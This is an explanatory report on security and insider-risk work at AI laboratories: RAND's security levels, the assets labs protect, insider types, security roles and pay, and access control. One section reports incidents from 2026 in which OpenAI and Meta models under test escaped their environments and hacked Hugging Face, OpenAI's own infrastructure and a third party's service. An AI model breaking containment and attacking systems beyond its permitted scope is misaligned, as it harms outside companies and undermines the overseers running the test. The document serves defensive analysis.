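# Security staff and insider-risk work at AI laboratories: hiring, access, internal red-teaming and emergency reassignment

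## Deciding what an AI laboratory must protect, and from whom

AI laboratories are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They employ security staff, some of whom came from cybersecurity firms and intelligence services, to protect their models, research and test environments. Much of this work resembles security at a bank, but there are two differences. A thief could copy a laboratory's most valuable files and leave the originals in place, so the theft might go unnoticed. Also, much of what competitors want is known by researchers, who give talks and change jobs.

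A company's insider-risk programme consists of the people, rules and tools it uses to prevent, detect and investigate harm by anyone who already has access. Before this work can start, somebody has to decide what is worth protecting and which attackers to plan for. No laboratory can protect everything against everyone, because the measures that would stop a foreign intelligence service also slow down the research.

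### The assets

Model weights, the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves, are the obvious place to start. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, gives two reasons for focusing on them. First, they are expensive to produce. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights would need only the model's architecture (its structure before training, which the weights might reveal anyway) and computing power to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Second, weights are comparatively easy to guard. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so monitoring has a fair chance of catching an attempt to copy them, and most people who use the model never need to read the file itself. The case for guarding weights no longer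 applies once a company publishes the model for anyone to download.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make models better, held in code, documents and people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) cites research finding that better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a thief one model that works immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

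A laboratory must also protect its environments, the computers on which it trains and evaluates its models. RAND's 2024 report considers five settings that need protection: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installations run by another organisation. It does not separately list the test environments that caused a lot of trouble in 2026.

Customer data is a more ordinary asset, but its loss quickly harms other people. Fireworks AI, an American company that supplies AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers, was breached twice in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that a criminal group took billing information and "secrets", the digital keys that let people or programs into a system. A second intrusion, through an outside cloud provider, exposed datasets and other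 AI-related data. The software company Notion then had to announce that the breaches had affected some of its own customers.

The last asset is the integrity of the models, which means protection from tampering as well as theft. Someone who alters training data, code or weights can change how a model behaves without taking anything. RAND's 2024 report puts integrity outside its scope, along with the confidentiality of training data and source code, and its 2026 report covers integrity only where it affects secrecy. RAND's security levels therefore grade resistance to theft. Many of the same controls would presumably hinder a saboteur too, but a high level does not guarantee that they will.

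### Security, safety and safeguards

Three groups of staff contribute to this, and outsiders often confuse them. The security team protects systems and information. The safety or alignment team studies how models behave and tries to limit harmful behaviour. The safeguards team prevents misuse by customers, for instance by blocking requests for help with weapons. Not all companies use these names or divide the work in the same way.

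The work of the security, alignment and safeguards teams is connected when model weights are stolen. If the alignment team has trained a model to refuse dangerous requests and the safeguards team has put a filter in front of it, a thief who copies the weights gets the trained refusals but not the filter, which stays on the company's servers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary with the weights could also remove safeguards such as the trained refusals and redistribute the model without them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a stolen model could run with no mitigations. One security failure can therefore undo the work of both other teams. The security team, in turn, can't judge how much protection the weights need without the safety team's findings about what the model can do.

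### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person with authorised access who harms the organisation, on purpose or by mistake, so the term covers very different people.

A malicious insider acts for themselves, out of grievance, greed or conviction, while a coerced or recruited insider acts for somebody else. RAND's researchers list bribery, extortion and seduction among the methods, as well as "candidate placement", in which an outside power gets its own person hired. A careless insider causes harm unintentionally, by talking too freely at a conference or leaving a system badly configured. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted took careless talk very seriously, because technical controls alone cannot stop it.

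When an outsider uses stolen credentials, the company's systems record an employee's account doing things that an employee is allowed to do. The investigation therefore starts as it would for an insider, although the outsider is not strictly one. RAND says measures that reduce the risk from staff also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as staff.

These distinctions matter because each kind of insider requires a different remedy. Screening before hiring might catch a planted candidate, but it won't stop an honest engineer from becoming careless later. Training helps the honest engineer but doesn't deter a thief. Security staff can rarely tell from an alert which kind of insider caused it.

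AI tools have made every kind of insider risk more serious. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that a laboratory's internal models can greatly increase the damage a malicious employee can do, and are themselves prime targets for theft. A coding assistant with broad access to the company's code may also show users material they have no permission to see, even when they are neither malicious nor careless.

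### RAND's five levels

To turn a list of assets into a security plan, a laboratory needs some idea of the attacker, and RAND's 2024 report is the most detailed public attempt to provide this for model weights. It lists 38 attack vectors, or routes by which someone might reach and copy weights, in nine categories. Several are standard in computer security, such as running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, and undermining or bypassing access controls. The others cover attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and other unusual access to networks, physical entry (up to military takeover), attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence (working through people).

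To judge which attackers could use which vectors, RAND interviewed 32 experts. Eight were senior security staff at leading AI companies, and only two specialised in insider threats, so the report's findings on that subject should be read with some caution. The experts rated, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with basic defences. RAND then sorted protective measures into five levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a type of attacker and including everything in the levels below it. It generally placed a measure in the lowest level whose attacker could feasibly use the vector that the measure blocks.

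| Level | Attackers the level should stop | Rough upper size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money and skill but begin with access |
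| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people with varied skills, one year, $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades |

Under RAND's definitions, a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, or most of them, whereas SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly make that claim.

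RAND's scale first covers insider threats at SL3. RAND explicitly excludes them from SL2, though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A laboratory could therefore meet the whole SL2 benchmark and still have no plan for threats from its own staff.

These numbers are judgements rather than measurements. RAND describes them as a rough centre of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The experts agreed fairly well about weaker attackers but much less about states, where the expensive decisions lie. RAND also suspects that its estimates are too low, since the most advanced operations tend to stay secret. It presents the levels as a guide for security teams and expressly not as a compliance standard.

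Outsiders have still used them to judge companies' security. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* article, two people familiar with security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic said that both companies rated at or slightly below level three. The sources are unnamed, and a rating of this kind depends heavily on judgment. But if the rating is right, neither company had securely reached the first level at which RAND's benchmark deals with insiders, and both were well short of the level meant to withstand routine operations by capable states. OpenAI replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment.

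### Why knowledge is harder to lock up than a file

RAND's benchmark calls for weights to be stored on servers rather than laptops from SL2 upward. That rule removes a whole class of attacks on employees' devices. No equivalent exists for algorithmic insights, because researchers write them into code, discuss them in messages, put them on slides and remember them when they leave work.

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, how hard an insight is to guard depends partly on its size and partly on how many people need it. A trick that fits into two sentences is easier to steal than a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code, and if forty engineers must know the trick to do their jobs, any of them could leak it. Rivals can also infer some insights from a model's speed or its answers. Their report finds no strong link between an idea's value and its size. The attention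 mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

The 2026 report keeps the nine categories of the earlier one and lists 44 attack vectors. Most come directly from the work on weights. Six are specific to insights, and five of those concern what people see, hear, remember or say: former employees, coaxing information out of staff in conversation, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, and reading over someone's shoulder. The sixth is tampering with training data so that a model later reveals insights. RAND held a workshop in May 2025 and collected the views of 20 experts, whose top concern was human intelligence. They also judged several vectors feasible even for amateurs, including exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and former employees, because these exploit the defender's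 mistakes and require little skill.

The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. The five insight levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match the same five classes of attacker. ISL1 adds little to ordinary good practice. At ISL2, teams informally share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments, labelled documents and an insider-threat programme. ISL4 separates the compartments cryptographically. ISL5 isolates the work completely, requires cleared staff and limits where they work and travel. A company may choose different levels for different assets. If it thinks thieves are more likely to target its weights, for example, it may choose level four for the weights and level two for its insights.

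The experts disagreed, partly along professional lines, about whether the upper levels are worth the cost. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray electronic signals were worth the money. Most of those from the intelligence world thought such measures essential for defending against states. Neither group had evidence from AI laboratories to settle the question, and the report leaves each company to decide what its ideas are worth.

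### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. A year later, that still appears to hold for the leading laboratories. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli summary of the *Financial Times* article on OpenAI and Anthropic, the article gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. In the autumn of 2026, Ro Khanna, the congressman for Silicon Valley, asked five AI companies for data on every known attempt to access their weights. Alper covered his letters for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* and wrote that few cases of weight theft are known, which leaves open the possibility that there have been some.

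Some events come close. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its day, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The Fireworks breaches may be a different kind of exception. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg, includes "partially created" AI models in what the intruders reached. This does not prove that the intruders copied the models, and Fireworks provides infrastructure for running models and is not a frontier laboratory.

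Distillation, the case most likely to cause confusion, means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies the other model's behaviour without taking its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three American security agencies accused six China-based companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further in a joint report that November, finding that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. RAND's 2024 list includes distillation, so whether to call it theft is partly a question of definition. The practical difference is large for a security team, because distillation can be done through the ordinary service that customers use, and tighter control over employees would not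 stop it.

A lack of public reports is weak evidence that no attacks have happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Long-running intrusions also often go undiscovered for years.

### Keeping attackers out and models in

Besides people trying to get in, laboratories had to deal in the summer of 2026 with models that got out during testing. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, reported OpenAI's admission that its systems had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Meta disclosed a similar incident two weeks later. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, report that Irregular, an outside firm that runs security tests for Meta, mistakenly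 gave a model internet access through a configuration error. The model then exploited a flaw in a third party's service.

Some of the engineering that prevents theft also helps contain models. For example, a barrier that stops traffic from leaving a test environment will stop a thief's upload as well as a model's stray connection. But RAND's scales grade human attackers by headcount, time and money, on the assumption that they are after the laboratory's secrets. A model under test starts on the inside, with whatever permissions the testers gave it, and it may harm a company that had no part in the test. A laboratory could therefore truthfully claim SL4 for its weights and still be unable to say how well it contains its models.

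## Choosing the security roles and hiring for them

Job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI give the most detailed public picture of how the two companies divide their security work. But companies write advertisements to attract applicants, and outsiders cannot check whether the people hired got the time or authority to do the work described. The companies also list duties without stating how much time each one takes, so any account of a working week involves some guesswork.

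### What the six main jobs involve

The chief information security officer, or CISO, runs the security department. According to Databricks' speaker biography *Jason Clinton*, the work of Anthropic's first CISO covers detection and response, compliance, physical security, security engineering and IT. He also promotes the department's part in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for matching safeguards to what its models can do. A CISO therefore probably spends much of the week deciding which weakness to fix first and how much delay to research a fix is worth. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have said publicly whom its CISO reports to.

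A detection and response engineer writes the rules that trigger security alerts and investigates the alerts. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, a post in its Security team, concentrates on insiders. The engineer automates parts of investigations, measures and adjusts the detection rules, and supplies technical evidence to the legal and human resources departments. Adjusting the rules may take more time than an outsider would expect, because a rule that flags every large download will produce too many alerts about researchers doing their jobs, while a looser one may miss a theft. Anthropic's guide for security applicants describes a similar Detection & Response group, with one team that builds the systems for collecting logs and another that handles incidents, whether the suspect is an outsider or an employee.

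According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026), AI systems at OpenAI triage almost all initial alerts before human analysts see them, while people remain responsible for high-impact decisions. This saves time but gives the engineer another system to check. The AI may discard a real alert that no one then sees, which is a more serious error than sending an analyst a false alarm that wastes a few minutes.

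An insider-risk investigator deals with people as well as logs. Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence* lists duties that include running investigations from start to finish, interviewing employees, watching for outsiders who target staff, and teaching colleagues about the risks. The investigator works with the IT, legal and human resources departments. In August 2026 the company advertised the job again as *Insider Risk Investigator* and added triaging alerts to the duties. It now wanted five to eight years' experience, including a year or two in the private sector, instead of at least eight. The salary was the same. Perhaps too few people had eight years' experience, or perhaps Anthropic had filled the senior post and wanted a more junior colleague.

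OpenAI has placed its insider risk investigator job in two different departments. A 2025 copy of the job posting, *Insider Risk Investigator*, puts it in the Security team and includes briefings for senior management. An undated copy puts it in Corporate Security, which looks after people, premises and other company assets, and ties the post to OpenAI's "commitment to the White House", presumably the voluntary pledges of 2023, which covered insider threats. The placement affects the work because an investigator in Corporate Security has colleagues who know the buildings and the staff, while one in the Security team is closer to the people who control the logs.

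Threat-intelligence analysts study the groups likely to attack the company. Anthropic calls its analysts engineers because they also build tools. Its *Security Engineer* advertisement for threat intelligence describes someone who takes malicious software apart, follows the attackers' infrastructure, writes the code that turns those findings into alerts, and trades information with other companies and with government. The post belongs to Detection & Response, so the analyst works alongside the people who must catch any new attack method the analyst learns of. Anthropic wants someone who can do both analysis and engineering, so an applicant who has only written assessments for others to act on would struggle.

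Anthropic has another threat-intelligence team, which looks for customers who misuse its Claude models against others. The analyst in Detection & Response would instead look for people trying to break into Anthropic itself. In its September report, Anthropic (2026) described cases that the misuse team had handled between December 2025 and August 2026.

Offensive security engineers attack their own employer's systems with its permission. Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Offensive Security* attacks the company's cloud systems, staff computers and servers as an advanced attacker would, sometimes in "purple team" exercises, where attackers and defenders work together. The engineer then presents the results to other engineers and executives, and so spends a good part of the week writing. OpenAI's *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products* has a narrower job in the company's Security team, mainly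 testing products such as Codex and Operator, which can act on a user's behalf. This engineer follows each weakness until it has been fixed and the fix has passed a test.

A security researcher on a safety or model-evaluation team does different work from other security staff. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* puts this role in the Policy organisation. The job is to measure what models can do in cyberattacks, run simulations in which AI attackers compete with AI defenders, and build demonstrations for policymakers. OpenAI's nearest equivalent, *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*, belongs to Preparedness, the team that tracks severe risks from the company's models. That role puts more weight on safeguards that stop customers from using models for serious attacks.

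These researchers don't appear to work for the CISO. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays a report in *Wired*, describes a July reorganisation that put OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. At Anthropic, they report through Policy or, in some posts, through Safeguards.

These differences aren't clear from the job titles. Anthropic's offensive security engineers, its Frontier Red Team and its Safeguards testers all do work called red-teaming, but only the offensive security engineers mainly target the company's own defences. An executive who hears that "the red team found nothing" therefore needs to know which team did the testing.

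### What a security background is worth in safety work

Security people are used to opponents who react. Someone testing a model might give it a list of dangerous questions and count the refusals, but a security tester will also ask what a determined person would try after the first refusal and what they could combine with a partial answer. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) calls for an engineer who imitates attackers that combine several methods to reach a goal. OpenAI employs a threat modeler in Preparedness to work out how its models could cause severe harm and whether its tests and safeguards cover those routes. OpenAI's *Model Policy, Frontier Cyber Risk* applies the same skill to rules for how a model should behave when a request could help either an attacker or a defender.

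Another habit that transfers is to assume that any single barrier will eventually fail. OpenAI's advertisement for the cyber-risk researcher describes layered safeguards covering prevention, monitoring, detection and enforcement. If two filters each miss one harmful request in a hundred, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss about one in ten thousand. If the same requests get past both, the figure stays at one in a hundred. Somebody who has investigated real intrusions is likely to check which case applies before trusting the lower figure.

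Experience with incidents also helps. People who have handled a breach know to limit the damage before arguing about the cause, and to keep the logs. They also tend to distrust a safeguard that nobody has tried to break. OpenAI's offensive security engineers must show that a weakness can be exploited and then confirm that the repair works. A safety team could hold a claim such as "the model no longer does this" to the same standard.

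That standard is harder to meet for a model because its behaviour is statistical. A program with a particular bug will usually fail the same way whenever the conditions recur, but a model may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. At that rate, a service that receives a million such requests would produce about a thousand failures. Testers can prove that a weakness exists with one successful attack, but a hundred failed attacks are only weak evidence that the next hundred will also fail.

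The familiar routine of finding a weakness, fixing it and closing the file doesn't fit models well, because there is often no patch. An engineer can correct a faulty line of code and check that the fault has gone. But to change a model's behaviour, a laboratory may have to train it further, which can alter other behaviour too, or put a filter around it, which leaves the underlying tendency in place.

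People with security backgrounds may find it hardest to adjust to failures that have no human attacker. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own research infrastructure. Help Net Security reports that they combined several weaknesses, including unknown software flaws and credentials leaked online. An investigator trained to ask who was behind an intrusion would have found no spy or criminal. A security background was still useful here, since the agents moved through the systems much as a human intruder might. It helps less when a model gives bad advice or misleads its operators without breaking into anything.

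Anthropic and OpenAI seem to disagree about whether security or machine learning is easier to teach. OpenAI asks for deep learning experience in its cyber-risk researcher and lists cybersecurity knowledge as "nice to have". For the Frontier Red Team, Anthropic looks for both deep security expertise and experience of research on AI agents. Its Safeguards red-team engineer needs experience in both attacking software and testing models, and its *Offensive Security Research Engineer, Safeguards* role is aimed at people who find software flaws. Neither company offers evidence in these advertisements that its preferred mix produces better safety work.

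### Careers from security into the laboratories

The best-documented careers are those of the laboratories' security chiefs. Jason Clinton spent more than a decade at Google, most recently protecting Chrome's infrastructure from persistent attackers, and became Anthropic's first CISO in April 2023. Hill reports in *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix* that Vitaly Gudanets then took over from him. Gudanets had been CISO at Netflix for nearly four years, after more than ten years at Google. Clinton stayed on as deputy, as The Stack also reports, and still held that post in May 2026, when he spoke at *Secure the Advantage* (2026), Anthropic's event for security chiefs.

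OpenAI has filled the post of chief information security officer (CISO) both by promotion and by outside hiring. Storyboard18's *OpenAI CISO Matt Knight steps down after over five years* (2026) reports that Knight joined in 2020 as the company's first security employee and rose to CISO. In his last years there he also led work on security products, and he resigned in January 2026. OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey in 2024 to share the CISO post with him. According to Mint's *Who is Dane Stuckey, OpenAI’s new Security Executive?*, Stuckey spent over ten years in digital forensics and incident response for companies, government and the intelligence community before he joined the data-analysis company Palantir as a detection engineer in 2014. He later became Palantir's CISO.

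All four joined security departments. Named examples of people moving from such work into a safety or evaluation team seem much harder to find in public, although both companies advertise for them. Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*, reports that Dylan Scandinaro came from an AI safety team at Anthropic to lead Preparedness. One appointment doesn't establish a pattern, but a security specialist who joins a safety team can't assume that the person in charge will share their training.

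Anthropic's interviews favour engineers. Its guide for applicants describes a coding test, a system-design exercise, a discussion of a past project, two days of remote interviews and reference checks. Candidates for management posts discuss strategy and leadership instead of taking the coding test. A former intelligence officer who has never written software would presumably have a better chance applying for investigative work, if Anthropic interviews investigators differently.

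### The market for former intelligence officers

*Help wanted*, a November 2026 Reuters article carried by The Straits Times, reported that AI companies were hiring former intelligence officers to protect themselves from espionage, theft of trade secrets and blackmail. Most salaries ran from $200,000 to about $500,000. Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks hiring, told Reuters that counter-intelligence recruitment was new at the leading AI companies. Over the previous couple of years, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and others had advertised more jobs that openly mentioned counter-intelligence. Revelio's finding is about how companies describe jobs, so part of the rise could come from new names for work that security teams already did.

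Such people have practice in noticing an approach before it becomes a theft, when a detection engineer would see nothing in the logs. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer at the consultancy Control Risks, told Reuters that she helps executives recognise when a seemingly chance meeting, at a gym or a coffee shop, may be an attempt to befriend, blackmail or recruit them.

The best-known people in the article do a different kind of work. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee in June 2024, more than two years before Reuters wrote about the 2026 hiring. David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, the NSA's former cybersecurity director, sit on the national security advisory council that Anthropic launched in August 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI added Dan Driscoll, a former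 Secretary of the Army. The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026) describes his job as advising OpenAI's leaders and working with outside partners on uses of AI in national security.

None of these four runs a security team. A board member can question management, vote on its plans and help replace the chief executive, but cannot immediately cut off a suspicious account. Members of an advisory council cannot outvote management. The four may still improve a company's decisions with their knowledge, and their reputations may reassure governments and customers. Judging a laboratory's daily defences requires knowing about its investigators and engineers, who rarely make the news.

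### Where security staff should sit, and whom they should answer to

A laboratory can keep its security staff in one department or place them inside research groups. Anthropic mostly keeps them in one department. Its guide for applicants describes specialised teams for identity and access, infrastructure, developers' tools, hardware, and detection, which work with the research groups as partners. A central department can apply one set of rules and see activity across the whole company, but it may not hear of a risky experiment until researchers have designed it.

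A security specialist who sits with the researchers hears about experiments earlier and understands them better, but may also come to share the researchers' deadlines. Anthropic tries to get some of the benefit without moving people, by having its security staff supply standards, training and ready-made components so that other engineers can build securely on their own. OpenAI has specialists in AI agents within its Security team. Its *Security Engineer, Agent Security* role covers protecting company assets from the particular risks of agents. Security researchers in the Frontier Red Team or Preparedness may look like embedded staff, but their job is to study models and safeguards, and labs shouldn't count on them to protect their colleagues' computers.

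Deciding who security should report to raises a similar problem. A head of engineering can order a fix directly, but usually also has to deliver the product on time. A CISO who reports to the chief executive or a board committee can object more freely, but may learn about plans late. OpenAI faced a similar choice for its safety teams in its July reorganisation. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that models were appearing at a faster pace and that coordination on safety had become harder. He wanted safety work to have an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models and launches. That is a sensible reason to keep safety teams close to those decisions, but the reorganisation also puts people who may need to delay a model under an executive responsible for research, just when the pressure to release quickly is growing.

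Reporting lines have limited effect. Kathy Lavinder, who founded the recruitment firm SI Placement, told Reuters that even well-staffed security teams "don't have a veto" over what executives do. Aernout Reijmer, who used to run security at the chip-equipment maker ASML, estimated that 90% of the companies he knows completely ignore the risk of a spy reaching an executive. His estimate is only an impression, but it suggests a practical reason to give the CISO a route to the board, since an investigator who can report only through the executive under suspicion has no good way to raise the problem.

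Laboratories also contract out some of the work. Anthropic's application security team runs a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report weaknesses, and its own engineers check the reports and coordinate the fixes. Consultancies such as Control Risks advise executives, and Meta used Irregular for its security tests. Contracting makes sense for a rare skill that the company needs for a few weeks. But a contractor with access is another potential insider, and Irregular's mistake with the Meta model shows that contractors can be careless. Staff investigations and daily alert monitoring seem poorly suited to outsourcing, since both depend on knowing what is normal inside the company.

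### Does the hiring drain public agencies?

The worry is based on high pay and a shortage of experienced people. Reuters reports that the salaries are well above those in the public sector, which Lavinder attributes to a relative scarcity of talent. Christopher Falkenberg, a former US Secret Service agent who now runs a risk-management firm, said that demand exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience. Experienced officers take years to train, so in the short run laboratories must hire them away from other employers.

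A laboratory's security hires do not always come at the expense of a government agency, however. Gudanets came from Netflix and Clinton from Google. Stuckey had worked for the intelligence community, but he had been at Palantir, a software company, for about a decade before OpenAI hired him. Driscoll had resigned after months of tension with the defence secretary. Anthropic's preference for insider-risk investigators with some private-sector experience also suggests that laboratories do not simply recruit straight from government, although the preference does not rule out candidates without that experience.

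The laboratories could also argue that the public benefits in return. An Anthropic job advertisement lists sharing information with government partners as a duty of its threat-intelligence engineers, and an attack that the company spots early may matter to an agency as well. Outsiders can't yet tell how much useful information is shared.

These examples are skewed toward famous people, because those are the people the press writes about. An agency might suffer more from losing ten mid-career analysts than from a retired director joining a board, but newspapers wouldn't report the analysts' departures. Resignation figures by destination would show whether agencies are losing staff to the companies, but neither Reuters nor the companies provide any. The pay gap makes such losses plausible, but the known careers don't demonstrate them.

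### Do cyber products and model tests take people from internal defence?

This worry is better supported, because the companies publish what they pay. People in the roles below spend most of their time on different things.

| Post | Main object of the work | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, insider-risk investigator | The company's people, data and systems | $245,000 to $305,000 |
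| Anthropic, offensive security engineer | The company's own systems | $300,000 to $320,000 |
| Anthropic, threat-intelligence engineer | Attackers who target the company | $320,000 to $405,000 |
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team researcher (cyber) | What models can do, and defences for the wider world | $320,000 to $850,000 |
| OpenAI, insider-threat engineer | The company's own systems and secrets | $266,000 to $385,000, plus equity |
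| OpenAI, offensive security engineer for agents | Products | $347,000 to $490,000, plus equity |
| OpenAI, cyber-risk researcher | Misuse of models by customers | $380,000 to $500,000, plus equity |

At both companies, the top of the pay range is higher for work on models than for internal defence, but the posts are not directly comparable. The OpenAI post for agent products is very senior, and the research posts call for machine-learning skills, which would be expensive in any department. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team range is so wide that it probably covers several levels of seniority, and it starts at the same figure as the threat-intelligence range. Still, an engineer who is good at both security and machine learning has a strong financial reason to choose work on models over internal defence.

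The companies are expanding this outward-facing work. Anthropic's *Lead, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, from August 2026, offered $485,000 to $690,000 to build a team that would help defend the wider world, work given the "highest priority" inside the Frontier Red Team. In October the company announced a long-term Cyber Mission with a similar purpose, which its *Security* news page describes as a commitment to "the systems everyone depends on". Anthropic has also sought a former CISO or deputy CISO to advise customers and support sales. At OpenAI, the Codex Cyber team builds security products for defenders, and the *Offensive Security Agent Engineer* role is for an expert who will build AI agents. Knight spent part of his last years as OpenAI's CISO on Aardvark, a product that uses AI to strengthen software.

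Some hires in this expansion do not take people away from defensive work. *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business* (Arroyo, 2026) reports the hiring of Graham Seamans, a salesman who would not otherwise be investigating alerts. A change in the job advertisements also proves little by itself. OpenAI's 2025 advertisement for a *Security Engineer* in offensive security covered the company's defences broadly, while the later one concentrates on agent products, but OpenAI may have filled the broader job.

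The companies' best reply is that security staff's work on products also improves the companies' own defences. After the July incident, OpenAI used its models to search its own systems for flaws, excessive permissions and unexpected connections, according to Help Net Security, and its coding tools now check changes for vulnerabilities. If one engineer's tool does the work of several analysts, a laboratory could move people into products and still be safer. But this account comes from OpenAI and gives no figures for how many weaknesses the tools found or missed. The company also needs staff with time to fix what the tools find.

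Anthropic can point out that it is hiring for internal defence too. When Gudanets joined, The Stack found it recruiting for incident response, cloud security and the protection of virtual machines. But an open post can mean that a company is investing in its defences or that it can't find anyone to hire, and a list of vacancies doesn't show which. The July breach exposed weaknesses at OpenAI, but it didn't show that a staff shortage had caused them.

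Headcounts would help, especially if a laboratory counted the people who defend its own systems separately from those who test models, build products or meet customers. It would also help to know how long the laboratory takes to fill internal posts and repair known weaknesses. A CISO could make a rough count by asking which of the company's security specialists would have to respond to an overnight alert.

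## Vetting staff and limiting what each person can reach

Besides hiring security staff, a laboratory can vet everyone else before and during their employment and limit what each person can reach. Limiting access is usually more dependable because it doesn't require guessing who will turn out to be untrustworthy. It also reduces the harm from careless colleagues and stolen passwords, which a background check won't predict.

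Security staff first sort the assets and count the people who can reach each one. They then replace permanent permissions with temporary access for particular tasks, and require two people for the most dangerous actions. After that, they vet people according to what they can still reach, and revoke access when people change roles or leave.

### Sorting assets and counting who can reach them

A laboratory can sort its assets fairly crudely. It might put published papers in one class, everyday code and documents in another, and reserve a third for the weights of its best models, the cryptographic keys that protect them and its most valuable training methods. Each asset in this top class needs an owner, a named person who decides who may use it.

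Counting everyone who can reach a file is hard because the official list of users leaves out those with indirect access. An administrator who can add names to the list can add her own. A backup program may hold a copy of the file, and an AI agent may have inherited all the permissions of the engineer it works for. Outside testers count too, and *Foundational Security Practices*, guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, calls for clear limits on how they may use the models they receive.

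Reuters reported in November 2026, in an article carried by NDTV, that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo". According to five people familiar with the company's practices, anyone who could open the code could also see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material.

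OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said that the monorepo does not contain all of its code, the critical details of its models, or the weights. Both accounts could be true if very few people can reach the weights while most engineers can learn a good deal about how OpenAI works from the code they can read. It would be useful to count the two groups separately, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a number for either.

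The number of people with access also matters when the attacker is an outsider, because if every engineer can open a repository, an attacker needs only one engineer's account. Hacktron AI, a cybersecurity firm, told Reuters that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached some internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to make similar attacks less likely.

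Internal search tools can widen access further. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool meant for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. These are allegations, and his lawyers didn't respond to Reuters. Probably few laboratories list executives' travel plans as sensitive assets, but an AI tool with access to all internal documents can collect them in seconds unless it is limited to documents the user is allowed to open.

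### Lending access for a task

Standing access is permission that a person or program holds all the time, not only when a task needs it. It conflicts with least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task requires. Security staff can start by checking access logs for unused permissions. Somebody who hasn't opened a restricted file for three months probably doesn't need permanent permission to open it, and removing that permission does little harm if they can get it back quickly.

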